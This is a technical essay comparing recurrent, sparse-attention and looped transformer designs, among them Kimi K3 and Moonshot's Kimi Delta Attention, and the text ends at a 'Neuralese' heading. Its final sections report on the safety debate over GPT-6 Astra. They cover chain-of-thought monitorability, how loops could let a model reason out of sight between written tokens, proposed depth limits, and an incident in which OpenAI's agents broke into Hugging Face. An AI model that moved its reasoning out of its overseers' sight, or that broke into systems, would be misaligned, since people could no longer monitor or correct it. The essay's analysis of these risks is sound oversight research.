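A model with frozen weights has to store in its prompt whatever it learns during a job, so longer jobs need longer prompts. A coding agent that reads a large repository and then works on it for hours could reasonably need a million-token prompt. Full attention is very expensive to run at that length, and recurrent layers are one way to cut the cost. There is fairly good evidence that hybrids can match transformers at up to tens of billions of parameters, and Kimi K3 shows that a mostly recurrent model can come close to the frontier. But developers can also make attention itself much cheaper to run, and some of the best have done that instead.

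### A million tokens of cache

Take a model with 64 layers, all using full attention. Each layer has 8 key–value heads of size 128 and stores every number in 2 bytes. For each token, a layer stores one key and one value per head, which takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes. For 64 layers and a million tokens, the KV cache comes to

$$4{,}096\ \text{bytes}\times 64\times 10^6\approx 262\ \text{GB}$$

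This would nearly fill the 288 GB of memory on an Nvidia B300, one of the largest AI chips, with the context of a single conversation.

If three in every four layers are recurrent, only 16 layers still need a growing cache, so it shrinks to 4,096 × 16 × 10⁶ bytes, or about 66 GB. The other 48 layers each keep a fixed state. If a layer has 64 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix of 4-byte numbers, its state takes 4.2 MB, and the 48 layers need 0.2 GB in total, whether the text is ten tokens long or a million. This is a disadvantage on texts shorter than 1,024 tokens, for which an ordinary layer's cache would take less than 4.2 MB.

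The cache also slows the model down, since full attention reads all of it to produce each new token. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second would need 33 milliseconds per token just to read a 262 GB cache, and 8 milliseconds for a 66 GB cache.

Recurrence saves arithmetic too. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that one head of Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in K3, performs about 7D² operations per generated token, where D is the head size. An ordinary attention head needs about 4tD operations when t tokens are in the cache. With D = 128, the two are equal at 224 tokens. At a million tokens, the ordinary head performs about 4,500 times as many operations. The saving hardly matters in a short chat, because the feed-forward blocks do most of the arithmetic there.

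### From linear attention to Kimi Delta Attention

Recurrent layers differ mainly in how they make room for new information. The table shows five of them in the same notation, where S is the state and each token's key k and value v are row vectors. The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. D is a diagonal matrix with a separate α for each channel, or row of the state.

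| Layer | New state | How old information leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$ | It doesn't |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_tS_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$ | Everything in a head fades at one rate |
| Delta rule | $S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}(v_t-k_tS_{t-1})$ | A new value replaces the old one under the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}(v_t-\alpha_tk_tS_{t-1})$ | Replacement, plus fading at one rate |
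| Kimi Delta Attention | $D_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}(v_t-k_tD_tS_{t-1})$ | Replacement, plus fading at a separate rate for each channel |

Linear attention only adds to its state, so values stored under similar keys get mixed together. In the example of the meeting that moved from 3 o'clock to 5, it returned 8. Mamba-2 with α = 0.5 would return 6.5. A much smaller α would bring the result close to 5, but would also erase nearly everything else stored in that head.

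The delta rule returns 5 because it reads the old entry before writing. If another key k′ is at right angles to $k_t$, then $k'k_t^{\top}=0$ and the update leaves the value stored under k′ unchanged.

With pure replacement, a stale fact stays in the state until another token uses its key. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds fading, but at one rate for the whole head, so a head that has to keep one thing for a long time has to keep everything for a long time. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each channel its own rate, so a single head could keep a document's subject while discarding the punctuation. If one channel retains 99% of its contents per token and another retains 50%, then after ten tokens the first still has about 90% and the second about 0.1%.

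The original Mamba also had fine-grained fading. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, writes its update as

$$s_t=\bar{A}_t\odot s_{t-1}+\bar{B}_tx_t$$

where x is the input and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so each part of the state can have its own rate. Mamba-2 gave that up for a simpler rule that runs faster on graphics processors. Neither version reads what is stored under a key before writing to it.

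Moonshot also had to adapt KDA to the hardware. The chunked calculation that makes training fast divides by the accumulated fading, which can become too small for a 16-bit number to represent. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, K3 prevents this by keeping the logarithm of each step's fading at or above −5. Over a block of 16 tokens, a channel can then shrink by a factor of at most e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴, which is still within range, so the whole block can run as dense matrix multiplication. Kimi Linear, the smaller model in which Moonshot first used KDA, had to handle some token pairs one by one.

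### What a fixed state loses

The storage limit of a fixed state also shows up in practice. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained models a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. Once the book had about 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

Zhou turns the storage limit into a general theorem. No model that reads text in order can have all three of these properties:

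- the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text;
- the size of the state doesn't grow either;
- the number of facts it can reliably recall grows in proportion to the length.

The proof works by counting bits. If each fact pairs a key with one of V possible values, n facts require n log₂V bits. A state of b bits can therefore hold at most about b / log₂V facts, with a small correction if the model may make some errors. One head with a 128 × 128 state at 16 bits per number has 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each fact takes 16.6 bits, so the head can recall at most about 15,800 facts, however long the text is. Zhou classified 52 architectures and found none with all three properties.

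The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain why K3 needs any attention layers. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 96 attention heads, and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the state of each KDA head as a 128 × 128 matrix. If all 69 recurrent layers have 96 such heads and use 4-byte numbers, their states total about 434 MB. K3's longest permitted prompt, a million tokens, takes up about 2 MB at roughly 17 bits per token, so the states have room for it some 200 times over.

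In practice, recall depends on how a layer uses that room. A head with keys of size 128 can have at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, and beyond that its entries start to interfere. In Zhou's own experiments, recall fell well short of the theoretical maximum. A recurrent layer also has to select what to store before the query arrives, whereas full attention keeps every key. If someone pastes in a phone book and then asks about the 400th name, attention can look it up, but a recurrent layer must have already stored that entry, with nothing to mark it as more important than the others. Adding a few attention layers fixes most of this recall problem.

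Keeping track of changing facts is a different skill from recalling them. In a shell game, for example, the player has to follow each swap to know where every cup ended up. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that state-space models such as Mamba with a fixed number of layers can't do this kind of tracking for arbitrarily long sequences. In their experiments on rearranging five objects, Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a conventional recurrent network needed only one.

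This result gives no reason to prefer attention, because transformers have the same limitation. It does give a reason to prefer some recurrent layers to others. Mamba can only shrink or enlarge parts of its state, and that will never swap two of them. The delta rule multiplies the old state by $I-\beta k^{\top}k$, and with $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and β = 2 this becomes

$$I-2k^{\top}k=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

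which swaps two rows exactly. K3 keeps β between 0 and 1, however. At β = 1 the same update replaces both rows with their average, so the information about which was which is gone. The title of *Complex KDA* (2026) promises to enhance KDA's expressivity, and researchers clearly think there is room for improvement. A model can also get round the limitation by writing out each step as text.

### Controlled comparisons

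The most useful experiments train a hybrid and a transformer on the same data and change as little else as possible.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), at Nvidia, ran an early large comparison using models with 8 billion parameters. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but were clearly worse at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. When given a phone book and asked for a number, they often produced one that shared several digits with the right one, about what one would expect from an imprecise memory. The team then trained a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens, with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. Those four attention layers were apparently enough for the hybrid to beat the matching transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The team predicted that it would also generate text up to eight times as fast.

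The Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports the comparison that led to K3. The team trained models with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One model used full attention throughout, with compressed keys and values. Another was a hybrid with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.2 for the full-attention model. On RULER, a set of long-document tasks, it scored 84.3 against 81.3 at 128,000 tokens. A third model with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA scored 47.9 and 80.5 on the same tests, so KDA's finer control over fading seems to have helped a good deal. At a million tokens, the hybrid generated text about six times as fast as the full-attention model.

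The team claimed this was the first hybrid of its kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons at short and long lengths and in reinforcement learning. But they ran the comparisons themselves and presumably tuned their own design more than the baseline. The training gain was also modest. From their scaling curves, the team estimated about 1.16 times the compute efficiency of full attention. The main reason to adopt KDA is that it processes long texts efficiently, and the better scores are a secondary benefit.

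Olmo Hybrid (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a useful check because its developers had no commercial interest in KDA. They followed the recipe for Olmo 3, their 7-billion-parameter transformer, but replaced its sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, again using three for every layer of full attention. The hybrid outperformed Olmo 3 on most of the standard tests and needed 49% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

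That is a much bigger gain than Moonshot's 1.16, but the baselines differ. Olmo 3 already limited three-quarters of its layers to recent text, so the experiment shows that recurrence makes better use of those layers than a sliding window does. It is weaker evidence about replacing full attention. Olmo Hybrid also saves little memory compared with Olmo 3, because a sliding window's cache is also limited in size. Merrill, who had proved what state-space models cannot track, led the project. He and his colleagues argue that hybrids can express computations that neither kind of layer can express alone, and that this is why they learn faster.

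The largest model in these comparisons had 48 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion were active. A much larger hybrid would better test whether the gains survive scaling up.

### Kimi K3

K3 is that larger hybrid, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, about 35 times as many as Kimi Linear does. It keeps the same ratio of KDA layers to full-attention layers, with 69 of the first and 24 of the second.

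Kimi K3 was slightly behind the best closed models. Moonshot AI concedes in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 56.0% with tools, against 58.0% for Sol and 63.0% for Fable 5. Independent rankings roughly agreed, and arxiviq reports that K3 came fourth on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

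A footnote in the announcement bears more directly on recurrence. BrowseComp asks a model to find obscure facts on the web, which can require a great deal of reading. Moonshot normally let K3 condense its history once it passed 300,000 tokens, and K3 scored 91.2% that way. With a million-token window and no condensing, three-quarters of K3's layers had to compress everything it read into a fixed-size state, but its score was only 0.8 points lower, at 90.4%.

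The 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 is much weaker evidence for recurrence, because the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes it to several changes. If KDA contributed the 1.16-fold gain measured in Kimi Linear, it would account for about a sixth of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. To be certain, Moonshot would have to train a full-attention version of K3 on the same data, which would cost at least as much as training K3 did. It doesn't appear to have done so.

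K3's scores may also be partly due to other companies' models. *Moonshot AI lance le modèle d'IA « Kimi K3.1 Pro »* reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, accused Moonshot of training K3 on data it had improperly extracted from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, K3's rank partly reflects Anthropic's work. The hybrid still had to be capable of learning what Fable could do, but we should be more careful about crediting K3's architecture for its scores.

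K3.1 Pro raised the score on the index from 44 to 55 in the autumn, only three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot attributes most of the gain to extra training after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning. So recurrence didn't cause the improvement, but it evidently didn't prevent it, even though sceptics had expected hybrids to struggle with the reasoning skills that reinforcement learning builds.

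### Why MiniMax went back

The sceptics had good reason to expect that. MiniMax had already built a 456-billion-parameter hybrid, MiniMax-01, with seven linear-attention layers for every softmax layer. In October 2025 it released M2, which used full attention in every layer, and a member of its pre-training team explained why in a post titled "Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?".

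The most worrying reason was that MiniMax's tests had missed a problem. In small models, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines information from several places. MiniMax found new tests that exposed this weakness, but couldn't be sure they would catch the next weakness.

The other reasons were practical. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and software for serving hybrids lacked good support for prefix caching and for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. The post still predicted that the case for efficient attention would strengthen as contexts grew faster than the supply of chips.

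K3 reasons well where MiniMax-01 didn't, and either of two changes might explain why. K3 has a better recurrent layer, since MiniMax-01's could only fade its memory and add to it, and K3 also uses about twice the share of full attention. But without an otherwise identical model that uses only full attention, nobody can rule out that such a model would reason better still.

Speculative decoding now works. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, reports that speculative decoding raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Precision remains at least partly a problem. K3 stores most of its expert weights in 4 bits, but SemiAnalysis assumes a 32-bit state in its analysis of the KDA software.

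Prefix caching was the hardest part of serving K3, according to an earlier post by vLLM (2026). An agent repeatedly sends the model nearly the same long prompt with a little more added, so the provider saves a lot by storing the work already done. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input, and says that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. At 90%, the average input price is $0.57 per million tokens. If caching failed, the customer would pay more than five times as much for input, an increase that could easily exceed whatever recurrence saves.

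However, a KDA layer can resume from an earlier point only if the program saved a copy of its state there. On the assumptions above, one copy for all of K3's recurrent layers takes 434 MB, so saving a copy at each of a million tokens would take 434 terabytes.

The program therefore saves copies only at certain points, for example every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, where the next request usually resumes. It can also wait until two requests share an opening, then save the state at the point where they diverge. Saving a copy every 32,000 tokens would still take about 13 GB for a million-token text. SemiAnalysis points out that caching makes a recurrent model's memory use grow with the length of the text, although far more slowly than with full attention.

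vLLM used to store recurrent states in large blocks, each covering thousands of tokens, and could reuse only whole blocks. Two requests that shared nearly all of their prompt could miss the cache because the shared part ended in the middle of a block. Moonshot and vLLM's developers fixed this for K3 by letting a match end inside a block, and the fix also works for other hybrids. MiniMax's complaint about caching was fair when it chose M2's design, but most of the work needed to address it has since been done.

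### Making attention cheaper instead

DeepSeek has tackled the same costs without recurrence. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in V3.2, a small extra component called an indexer gives each earlier token s a relevance score for the current query:

$$\rho_s=\sum_h w_h\,\max\left(0,\ q_h\cdot k_s\right)$$

The indexer scores each earlier token s by adding up results from its heads. Each head h compares a short query with a short key for s, sets any negative result to zero, and multiplies the result by a weight $w_h$. The main attention layer then reads only the highest-scoring tokens, typically 2,048. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total work grows with the square of the length, but it does far less arithmetic per token than full attention.

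Sparse attention works because most tokens hardly matter to any given query. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* found that, at 128,000 tokens, attending to the best possible selection of about 4% of the text captured 82% of the attention weight and retrieved facts almost as well as attending to all of it. In practice, the indexer has to estimate which tokens belong in that selection.

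DeepSeek V4 also compresses the cache, merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries before selecting among them. This saves memory as well as reading time, but the model can no longer attend to those tokens individually. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes V4's main aim as making million-token contexts cheap to serve, which is also the main attraction of recurrence.

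The next table applies these methods to the 64-layer example. "Compressed" means the 576-number vector per token from DeepSeek's latent attention, and "sparse" means reading 2,048 tokens per layer. The figures leave out the indexer's keys, which would add to both columns for sparse designs.

| Design | Stored for a million tokens | Read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 262 GB | 262 GB |
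| Three layers in four recurrent | 66 GB | 66 GB |
| All layers compressed | 74 GB | 74 GB |
| All layers sparse | 262 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Three in four recurrent, the rest compressed | 19 GB | 19 GB |
| Three in four recurrent, the rest compressed and sparse | 19 GB | 0.2 GB |

Compression alone saves nearly as much memory as making three-quarters of the layers recurrent, and the model remains a transformer by almost any definition. This is the best reason to doubt that the cost of attention will force developers to adopt recurrence. If hybrids were the only alternative to full attention, which needs 262 GB, everyone would presumably build them. But compression is well tested and reduces the requirement to 74 GB, so developers have much less reason to accept the problems that MiniMax described.

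But developers can also combine the methods. Recurrent layers can cut an already compressed cache by almost another three-quarters. K3 uses both. SemiAnalysis guessed in August that a future generation such as K4 would replace K3's expensive full-attention layers, but K3.1 Pro has already replaced them with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

The two kinds of layer may offset each other's weaknesses. Sparse attention can find a particular sentence in a long document but does worse on questions that depend on the whole text. A recurrent layer processes the whole text and might be better at keeping a running tally, though it could fail to retain a particular sentence. I would be surprised if this fully explained K3.1 Pro's results, given how much extra training it had, but it is a sensible reason to use both.

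### Where the open developers have ended up

The leading open developers now fall into two groups. Alibaba's Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron and Moonshot's Kimi models combine attention with recurrence, while DeepSeek has stayed with attention and keeps reducing the compute it needs. MiniMax has joined DeepSeek by moving from full to sparse attention in M3 instead of going back to recurrence.

Each company's choice probably depends partly on what it already does well. DeepSeek invented latent attention and has years of experience with it, and Moonshot has written and released its own fast software for KDA. Both approaches have produced strong models, but the models differ in size, data and training, so it is impossible to tell from their scores which approach is better.

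The Chinese company Z.ai is better evidence because it has tried both sparse attention and recurrence. Its GLM-5.2 used DeepSeek's sparse attention. According to Raschka, the newer GLM-5.3-Flash combines sparse attention with Moonshot's recurrent KDA layers. Z.ai therefore added recurrence even though it already had an efficient form of attention that worked. A Flash model is smaller than a flagship and safer to experiment with, so the company may still decide against recurrence for its largest models. Still, recurrence would probably spread this way if the remaining savings in compute were worthwhile.

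## Does hard reasoning push loops into frontier models?

Most of Kimi K3's layers carry a state along the text, which saves memory. A looped transformer instead runs each token through the same layers several times. This saves no memory on long texts and usually requires more. Loops are attractive because hard problems take many steps in a row, and looping lets a small set of layers perform more of them. Loops help small models reason, but the gains shrink after a few passes. In one of the most careful comparisons so far, they saved 7–18% of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably uses loops, although the evidence is second-hand.

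### Why layers run out

Each layer of a transformer can build only on the output of the layers below it. A model with 100 layers therefore gets at most 100 layers of processing in a row for each token, however hard the question. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because when layer 40 attends to an earlier token, it reads a key and a value that depend only on that token's first 39 layers. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down.

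The one exception is the text the model writes. Once it has written a token, that token enters at the bottom layer for the next prediction. This is why it helps a model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its answer. A thousand tokens of reasoning give a 100-layer model up to 100,000 layers in a row. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up training models to reason this way in mid-2023.

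But a written token can carry far less information than a vector inside the model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000, even if no model uses all of that capacity. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) gives this difference as one reason to rerun layers instead of writing out the reasoning. A chain of thought also takes up more of the context with every step, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, while a loop adds no text.

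How soon the layers run out depends on the problem. Suppose a prompt lists just over 1,000 employees in random order, each with the name of their manager, and they form a single chain of command. Finding the person 1,000 levels above the most junior clerk takes about 1,000 steps if you follow the chain one link at a time. A quicker method first finds every employee's manager's manager, two levels up, then uses those results to find the person four levels up, and so on. The distance doubles each round, so ten rounds cover 1,024 levels, and attention can do all the look-ups in a round at once.

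*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can decide whether two points in a network are connected. It can also recognise regular languages, which includes tracking problems such as the shell game. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do neither for arbitrarily long inputs.

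In practice, this is a weak argument for loops. Twenty rounds of doubling cover a million tokens, so 40 layers are enough if each round takes two. Large models already have more than 40 layers, though they may not learn the doubling shortcut. Extra depth matters more when nobody knows a shortcut, as with a program where each step depends on the previous result. A model has to run such a program step by step, in text or in its layers.

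### Inside a looped transformer

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the model that most of the later debate refers to. It is called Huginn, and it has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers. Two entry layers, P, turn the text x into a first set of vectors, e. Four core layers, R, then run r times, and two exit layers, C, produce the prediction:

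$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1})\ \ \text{for}\ i=1,\dots,r,\qquad \text{output}=C(s_r)$$

Each loop receives both the result of the previous loop, $s_{i-1}$, and the original vectors e. The core therefore still has access to the question on its thirtieth pass, even if earlier passes have changed the working state greatly.

With r loops, a token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. One loop gives 8 layers, and 32 loops give 132, more than GPT-3's 96. The weights take up the same space in both cases.

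During training, the team picked the number of loops at random so the model would learn to work at many depths. Whoever runs the model can then choose how many loops to use, such as 8, 32 or 64. The model can also stop early on an easy token, once another loop hardly changes its probabilities for the next word.

Looping saves only on weights. At 32 loops, Huginn runs 16.5 times as many layers as at one, and each loop must finish before the next can start. Memory for the context also grows. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that the standard method stores separate keys and values for every layer in every loop. If each layer stored 4,096 bytes per token, as in the 64-layer example, a million tokens would take 33 GB at one loop and 541 GB at 32. For a company that had just replaced most of its attention layers to shrink the cache, looping would enlarge it again.

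If loops shared one set of keys and values, the cache wouldn't grow. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, tried this. According to *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), sharing halved the cache but made the model worse, so the developers released the version with separate caches.

### What extra loops buy

Developers of the larger looped models have mostly settled on far fewer loops than Huginn:

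| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 8 | 32 | 132 | 0.8 trillion |
| Ouro-1.4B (2025) | 24 | 4 | 96 | 7.7 trillion |
| Ouro-2.6B (2025) | 48 | 4 | 192 | 7.7 trillion |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 22 | 2 | 44 | 28 trillion |

Huginn's gains from extra loops depended on the task. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene, levelled off after about eight loops. Its scores on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which contains short programming tasks, kept improving with more loops. Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept, and they trained only one model at full scale.

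Diminishing returns also show up in smaller, more systematic tests. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) trained a four-layer model with 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 loops and compared it with ordinary models of the same effective depth. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the depth, so each doubling added about the same amount, even though it took twice as many extra loops as the doubling before. On simple reasoning tasks, extra loops had about 1.19 times the effect of extra ordinary layers, even though loops add no new weights.

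Loops seem to help a model use the information it has stored rather than store more. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment, *Beyond Parameters*, that measured memory and reasoning separately. Looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise, but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Ouro's developers reached a similar conclusion from their own controlled experiments.

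Ouro is the best-known attempt to train looped models on a large amount of text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that its versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters match leading models with up to 12 billion. But the larger Ouro runs its layers four times, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, in both training and use. Matching a 12-billion-parameter model therefore saves a lot of memory for weights but only a little compute. The models it matched were also trained on different data.

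Ouro also has a gate that learns when to stop looping. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives the formula that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T_{\max}}p(t\mid x)\,\mathcal{L}^{(t)}-\beta H(p)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{(t)}$ is the loss if the model stops after loop t, p(t | x) is the probability the gate gives to stopping there, and H is the entropy, which is high when the gate spreads probability across the loops. Suppose the losses after loops one to four are 2.00, 1.80, 1.70 and 1.69, and β is 0.1. Always stopping at loop four gives a total of 1.69. Spreading the probability evenly gives an average loss of 1.80, but the entropy term lowers the total to 1.66. This lower total keeps the gate from settling on the last loop before the model has learned to give good answers earlier. In a second stage, the developers freeze the rest of the model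 and train the gate on how much one more loop would help. Stopping early does not yet save compute in the released code, which Raschka found runs all four loops and then picks one.

Nanbeige's developers tried more than two passes and got small improvements, but training was slower and less stable. They also found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting a finished transformer, so adding loops may take companies more compute than adding recurrent layers.

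None of these comparisons settles whether a looped model beats an ordinary one that uses the same compute and memory. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, was designed to test this. The researchers ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice and offset the extra compute by making the vectors narrower. That removed parameters, so they added experts until the total matched the ordinary model's, and they adjusted the attention heads to keep the caches comparable. They tested sizes up to 54 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They estimate from fitted curves that the looped design needs 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

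That is an efficiency gain of 1.07-fold to 1.22-fold, about the same as Moonshot reported for Kimi Delta Attention (1.16) and Attention Residuals (1.25). This figure may understate the benefit for hard reasoning, because loss averages over all kinds of text and loops do little for remembering facts. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Fortune) that studies have shown savings of 50% to 90%, but he names none of them. Savings that large would be more plausible for parameters than for compute.

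Scale seems to matter as well. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that sends each token through the shared layers one, two or three times, did worse than an ordinary transformer at 135 million parameters, the smallest size tested. At larger sizes it caught up and often did better, though the two were close at the largest training budget. Small scale might partly explain why the Universal Transformer did so badly in the tests by Narang and colleagues, which used a single small model size.

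### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the report. The report compared the method to that of Geiping and colleagues and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible. The report also claimed, in a line that Raschka quotes, that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning".

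That last claim caused alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew's *Astra’s black box problem*. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Greenblatt was one of the investigators who relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

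Pachocki responded on 2 September, calling the reporting confused and writing that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that doing so is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

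His statement limits the depth but leaves open how Astra reaches it. Raschka points out that OpenAI could have used up to twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka still thinks some form of looping is highly likely because the technique has done well in published research, but he treats it as unconfirmed. Kahn goes further than the Pachocki post he quotes, presenting looping as a fact and saying that OpenAI researchers told critics they had limited it. Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to improve its abilities, but the company had not confirmed this when TNW (2026) covered the dispute on 5 September.

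If Astra does loop, the number of loops is probably small. A single pass through a modern model is probably at least half as deep as GPT-4, so a total depth of at most twice GPT-4's allows about four loops if the whole stack repeats. The guess in the LessWrong post is three or four. Speculation that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is also looped rests on hints such as a jump in its score on one test, which could have many other causes.

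Raschka doubts that loops explain why Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. More capable models have always needed fewer tokens because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in that family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody takes that as evidence that Sol is dangerously opaque.

This is a good reason not to infer loops from short reasoning, but it is less reassuring about whether we can follow a model's reasoning. If Sol writes less than Luna because it does more of the work inside the network, then Sol's reasoning is also harder to follow, and people have just been slower to worry about it. Raschka's comparison shows that this problem isn't specific to looping, but it could be real for models with and without loops.

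Scott Alexander, in a September post at Astral Codex Ten, explains why Pachocki talks about depth instead of loops. If devising a harmful plot takes 1,000 layers of processing, a model with 100 layers has to write down its progress about ten times, and somebody may read it. Safety therefore depends on how many layers the model can run between written tokens. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's depth, but if it was 120 layers and Astra's is 180, the extra 60 allow the same amount of hidden thought whether they are new layers or repeats.

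Alexander also thinks a repeated layer is worth less than a new one, because it adds no new knowledge or ways of thinking. He compares loops to giving a mathematician more time, and new layers to hiring a better mathematician. So at equal depth, a looped model is probably no more worrying than an ordinary one, and perhaps slightly less.

### Whether the number will go up

Greenblatt replied to Pachocki that a low depth today could be just an adjustable setting. Huginn's users can choose 64 loops as easily as 8. If OpenAI trained Astra in the same way, or could teach it to use more loops with a little extra training, a competitor's release might be enough to make the company increase the number. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, because adding layers means training a deeper model. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether Astra can run much deeper, whether it is unusually good at reasoning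 without writing, and whether the design makes depth easy to scale in later models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, was more worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

The experiments suggest that a race to hundreds of loops would be a poor use of money at present. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a research survey that was written by an AI model and mostly unchecked by the post's author. According to the survey, an unmodified looped model with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, and the largest looped model published by July, with 20 billion parameters, uses two loops. Some details may be wrong, but the pattern fits Ouro and Nanbeige. For a fixed budget,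 doubling the layers run per token also roughly halves the number of reasoning tokens, and Alexander assumes OpenAI chose the balance that worked best.

Companies may also want to hide reasoning from competitors. Kahn notes that competitors can train models on a rival's written reasoning, and that hiding part of it would make this harder. But OpenAI already hides most of its models' reasoning from customers, so moving it into the activations would add little protection.

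It is hard to say how much depth would be dangerous. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed that an AI still reasons mainly in text if it can't perform more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still meet the test. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers such generous limits close to worthless. Circuit complexity experts told him that you can infer little from a limit on depth unless it is very low.

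One measurement quoted in the LessWrong post supports Irving. Its author had worked on a study of how long a task AI models can complete without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person. The study found that the length doubled when the number of layers rose by only 1.3 times. A model with twice as many layers could then handle tasks about six times as long:

$$2^{\,\ln 2/\ln 1.3}\approx 6.2$$

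On that estimate, a change "within a factor of two" could still be large. The author warns that the measurement has several confounders, and deeper models also tend to be bigger and better trained. Loops would presumably achieve less than new layers. Even so, a factor of two in depth doesn't necessarily mean a factor of two in what a model can work out unseen.

### Neuralese

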